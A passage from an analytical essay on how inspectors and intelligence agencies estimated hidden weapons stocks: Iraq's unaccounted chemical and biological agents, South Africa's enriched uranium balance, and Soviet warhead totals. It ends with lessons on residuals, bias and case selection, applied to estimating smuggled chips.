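After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its chemical weapons and have them destroyed under international supervision (UNSCOM, *Status of the Verification of Iraq's Chemical Weapons Programme*). UNSCOM was the UN inspection body until 1998, and its successor, UNMOVIC, inspected Iraq from November 2002 to March 2003. Iraq handed over many weapons, but in the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed others and kept poor records.

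The inspectors drew up material balances like those for nuclear plants, subtracting the weapons that Iraq had used and those they could confirm it had destroyed. One of the most alarming residuals came from two Iraqi accounts of the war with Iran. Iraq had declared using 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, while an air force document put the number at 13,000:

19,500 − 13,000 = 6,500 bombs unaccounted for

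Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Security Council in January 2003 that these bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. The subtraction shows that two records of a long war differed, not that Iraq still had any of the bombs. Even if Iraq had kept them, much of the agent might have been useless by 2003. UNMOVIC (2006) reported that Iraq's wartime programme could not make weapons good enough to store as reserves.

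Iraq made matters worse by giving false accounts of what it had destroyed. For example, it claimed that 15 special missile warheads had arrived at a site called Nibai on 8 July 1991 and been destroyed there the next day. UNSCOM checked aerial photographs from 9 July and found no warheads and no sign of destruction. Other Iraqi claims proved correct. A false account of how weapons were destroyed gives inspectors good reason to doubt that they were destroyed at all, but this inference can be wrong. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed all 20 of its concealed chemical warheads for Al Husayn missiles in the summer of 1991.

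Anthrax was another large gap. Iraq declared that it had made about 8,500 litres and destroyed all of it, but UNMOVIC thought there could be another 10,000 litres, partly because of the nutrients Iraq had imported for growing bacteria. In March 2003 Iraq offered a way to verify how much anthrax and VX nerve agent it had destroyed, according to UN News' *Iraq destroys six more banned missiles, to give UN VX and anthrax* (2003). The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* describes how UNMOVIC also had the names of scientists involved in destroying anthrax, but its inspectors had to leave before they could interview them. After the invasion, one of the scientists reportedly said that her staff had dumped some of the anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces in 1991 and had been too afraid of him to tell the UN.

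Blix told the Security Council that when items were unaccounted for, UNMOVIC needed credible accounts of them, or the items themselves, "if they exist", leaving open whether Iraq still had them. American intelligence agencies, by contrast, judged in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and that it probably held between 100 and 500 tonnes of chemical agent, much of it made within the previous year.

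This conclusion rested partly on the UN's residuals and partly on apparently separate evidence that Iraq had resumed production. Much of that evidence was weaker than it seemed. An Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, codenamed Curveball, had described biological weapons factories mounted on trucks. The US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports based on his interviews with German intelligence, so, as with the forged Niger documents, many reports came from one source. American officials also cited three other sources for the trucks. The agency had already labelled one of them a fabricator, but the warning did not reach the people who needed it.

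A US commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb investigated the failure and reported in March 2005. It found that virtually all the intelligence on the mobile factories came from Curveball, who had made it up. He admitted this to The Guardian in 2011. Analysts had also noticed more activity by suspicious tanker trucks in satellite images in 2002 and concluded that Iraq was moving or making chemical weapons. The commission found that American satellites had begun photographing the sites more often, which may have been the only reason analysts saw more trucks.

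The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and found no credible sign that Iraq had made chemical munitions since. The group's account of the destruction relies heavily on one Iraqi scientist, Mahmud Firaj Bilal. The group could not physically verify his story, though the UN had confirmed some of it.

Some chemical weapons did remain in Iraq in 2003. The New York Times reported in 2014 that American troops had found roughly 5,000 old chemical warheads, shells and bombs there, all made before 1991. Many were corroded, and nobody has shown that Saddam's government was keeping them as a usable arsenal. The Iraq Survey Group, which had found only a small number by 2004, therefore also underestimated what was left.

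The main mistake was to treat a residual as a stock. American analysts had in effect counted Iraq's undocumented destruction as zero because nobody could prove how large it was. An honest range for what remained would have started near zero and allowed for decay.

### South Africa's enriched uranium

South Africa's government, by contrast, wanted inspectors to succeed. It had built six nuclear bombs in the 1970s and 1980s and then dismantled them. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material that autumn. President F. W. de Klerk did not reveal the bombs until March 1993.

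The IAEA had to decide whether the list included all the highly enriched uranium the country still had. This is uranium with a large share of the isotope uranium-235, which natural uranium contains at only 0.71%. South Africa had enriched it at a pilot plant at Valindaba, near Pretoria, and inspectors used the plant's operating records to calculate a balance:

uranium-235 in feed = uranium-235 in product + uranium-235 in tails + losses

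The tails are the leftover uranium, and there is a great deal of it. The IAEA did not publish the full figures, but an invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose a plant made 1,000 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium and left tails containing 0.45% uranium-235. It would have used 343 tonnes of natural uranium and produced 342 tonnes of tails. In kilograms of uranium-235, ignoring losses,

2,439 = 900 + 1,539

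If the tails contained 0.44% uranium-235 rather than 0.45%, they would hold about 34 kilograms less of it, which could have gone into the product. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so an error of 0.01 percentage points in the tails figure could hide a bomb's worth of material. In 1979, a chemical reaction inside the plant had also caused a large loss of uranium gas and shut the plant down for months, which made the real balance harder to reconstruct.

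In 1992 the inspectors' calculation showed an apparent discrepancy in uranium-235. After more work on the records, the IAEA concluded in September 1993 that the amount the plant could have produced was consistent with the amount South Africa had declared. It found no indication that the list was incomplete, but warned that completeness is inherently hard to verify in a country that has run a large nuclear programme for years.

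"Consistent" means that some material could still be missing, and outsiders cannot calculate how much because the details are confidential. The result is more convincing than a balance alone because inspectors could compare the records with the material in storage, question staff and visit former weapons sites. To hide a large amount, officials would have had to alter years of operating logs so that they still agreed with all the other evidence. The IAEA also accepted a standing invitation to visit further sites, so it could keep testing its conclusion.

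### Soviet nuclear warheads

No inspector has had similar access to the records of Soviet warheads. In September 1993 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's atomic energy minister, said that the Soviet arsenal had peaked at 45,000 warheads in 1986. Western analysts had commonly put the peak at about 33,000. If Mikhailov was right, their estimate was 27% too low.

Analysts had mostly estimated the arsenal from the weapons that carried the warheads. They could count missile silos, submarines and bombers in satellite images, and they had a good idea from tests and arms-control talks of how many warheads each could carry. Warheads for shorter-range weapons were much harder to estimate, because the same gun or aircraft could use either nuclear or ordinary munitions, and analysts couldn't tell a crated spare warhead in a bunker from any other crate.

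The error was probably concentrated in these less visible warheads, which satellites could not count. Suppose that about 10,000 of the warheads were on long-range weapons, roughly the number the two superpowers later counted under their START treaty. Western analysts would then have estimated 23,000 others, against 35,000 by Mikhailov's figure, an underestimate of about a third.

In May 1992 a senior American intelligence officer, Lawrence Gershwin, told Congress that about 30,000 warheads remained, plus or minus 5,000. His estimate does not necessarily conflict with Mikhailov's 45,000, which was for 1986. If Russia had dismantled 2,000 more warheads than it built each year after that, the total would have fallen to about 33,000 by 1992, within Gershwin's range.

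Mikhailov's figure is an official's statement, not an audited count. Russia has not published yearly totals that outsiders could check it against, and it is unclear whether he included retired warheads awaiting disassembly. Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, who maintain one of the main public estimates of nuclear arsenals, later put the 1986 total at about 40,000.

Plutonium production provides a rough check on the figure of 45,000 warheads. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates that the Soviet Union and Russia made about 145 tonnes of plutonium for weapons. That is 3.2 kilograms for each of 45,000 warheads, or enough for only about 36,000 at 4 kilograms each, a common rule of thumb. This is a reason for some caution about the figure, but it does not rule it out, because some warheads may have used less plutonium, or only uranium.

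Earlier estimates of Soviet warheads had been too high. Garthoff reports that in August 1950 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 available atomic bombs, when it had no stockpile of ready weapons. But in the mid-1950s American agencies underestimated both the uranium available to the Soviet Union and its production of uranium-235.

### Comparing the errors

| Stock | Estimate | Later evidence | Main source of error |
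|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet ICBM launchers, mid-1961 | 50 to 100 (June 1961) | 4 | Assumption shared by all agencies |
| Iraqi chemical agent, 2002 | 100 to 500 tonnes | Scattered old munitions | Residual read as a stock; duplicated evidence |
| South African enriched uranium, 1991 | Declared amount, unpublished | Consistent with plant records | Apparent gap in the uranium-235 balance |
| Soviet warheads, 1986 | About 33,000 | 40,000 to 45,000 | Poor evidence for less visible warheads |

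The stated ranges for the missiles and for Iraq, which were not 90% intervals, did not contain the true values. The missile ranges reflected different production assumptions and different agencies' views, so they were narrow whenever the agencies agreed, even if the agencies lacked good evidence. For mid-1961, only the Army and Navy's estimate of "a few" was right, but it was so vague that it could not have been wrong by much.

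Analysts were right about some of the motives. The Soviet Union did want a large force, and had 209 operational launchers by the mid-1960s. The Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended. In both cases, analysts too readily inferred what a government had from what it wanted and what it had once been able to make. The warhead estimates, by contrast, were too low because analysts relied more on what they could count.

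Correcting for a known bias is also risky. After the missile gap, American estimates of Soviet ICBM launchers became too low, so lowering new estimates because earlier ones had been too high would not have helped. According to CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, the later underestimates were about as large as the earlier overestimates in number of launchers, but much smaller as a percentage of the force.

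### How the choice of cases can mislead

These cases are a poor guide to how often such estimates fail, because large errors lead to inquiries and books while accurate estimates attract little attention. In the September 1961 document that sharply cut the estimate of Soviet ICBMs, the agencies also put Soviet medium-range missile launchers at 250 to 300. Few people remember that figure, which was essentially unchanged from three months earlier and was supported by the new photographs.

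Stocks that stayed hidden are missing from these comparisons. Baker found no major "known" failures in the strongest systems for verifying nuclear treaties, but known failures exclude any violation that a government has successfully hidden, much as known smuggling cases exclude most careful smugglers.

The cases also come from governments, which usually keep central records and employ people whom inspectors or historians can later question. Smuggled chips have many owners, and probably nobody has a complete list of the chips. Even if every smuggler cooperated, their combined records might not show how many chips reached China.
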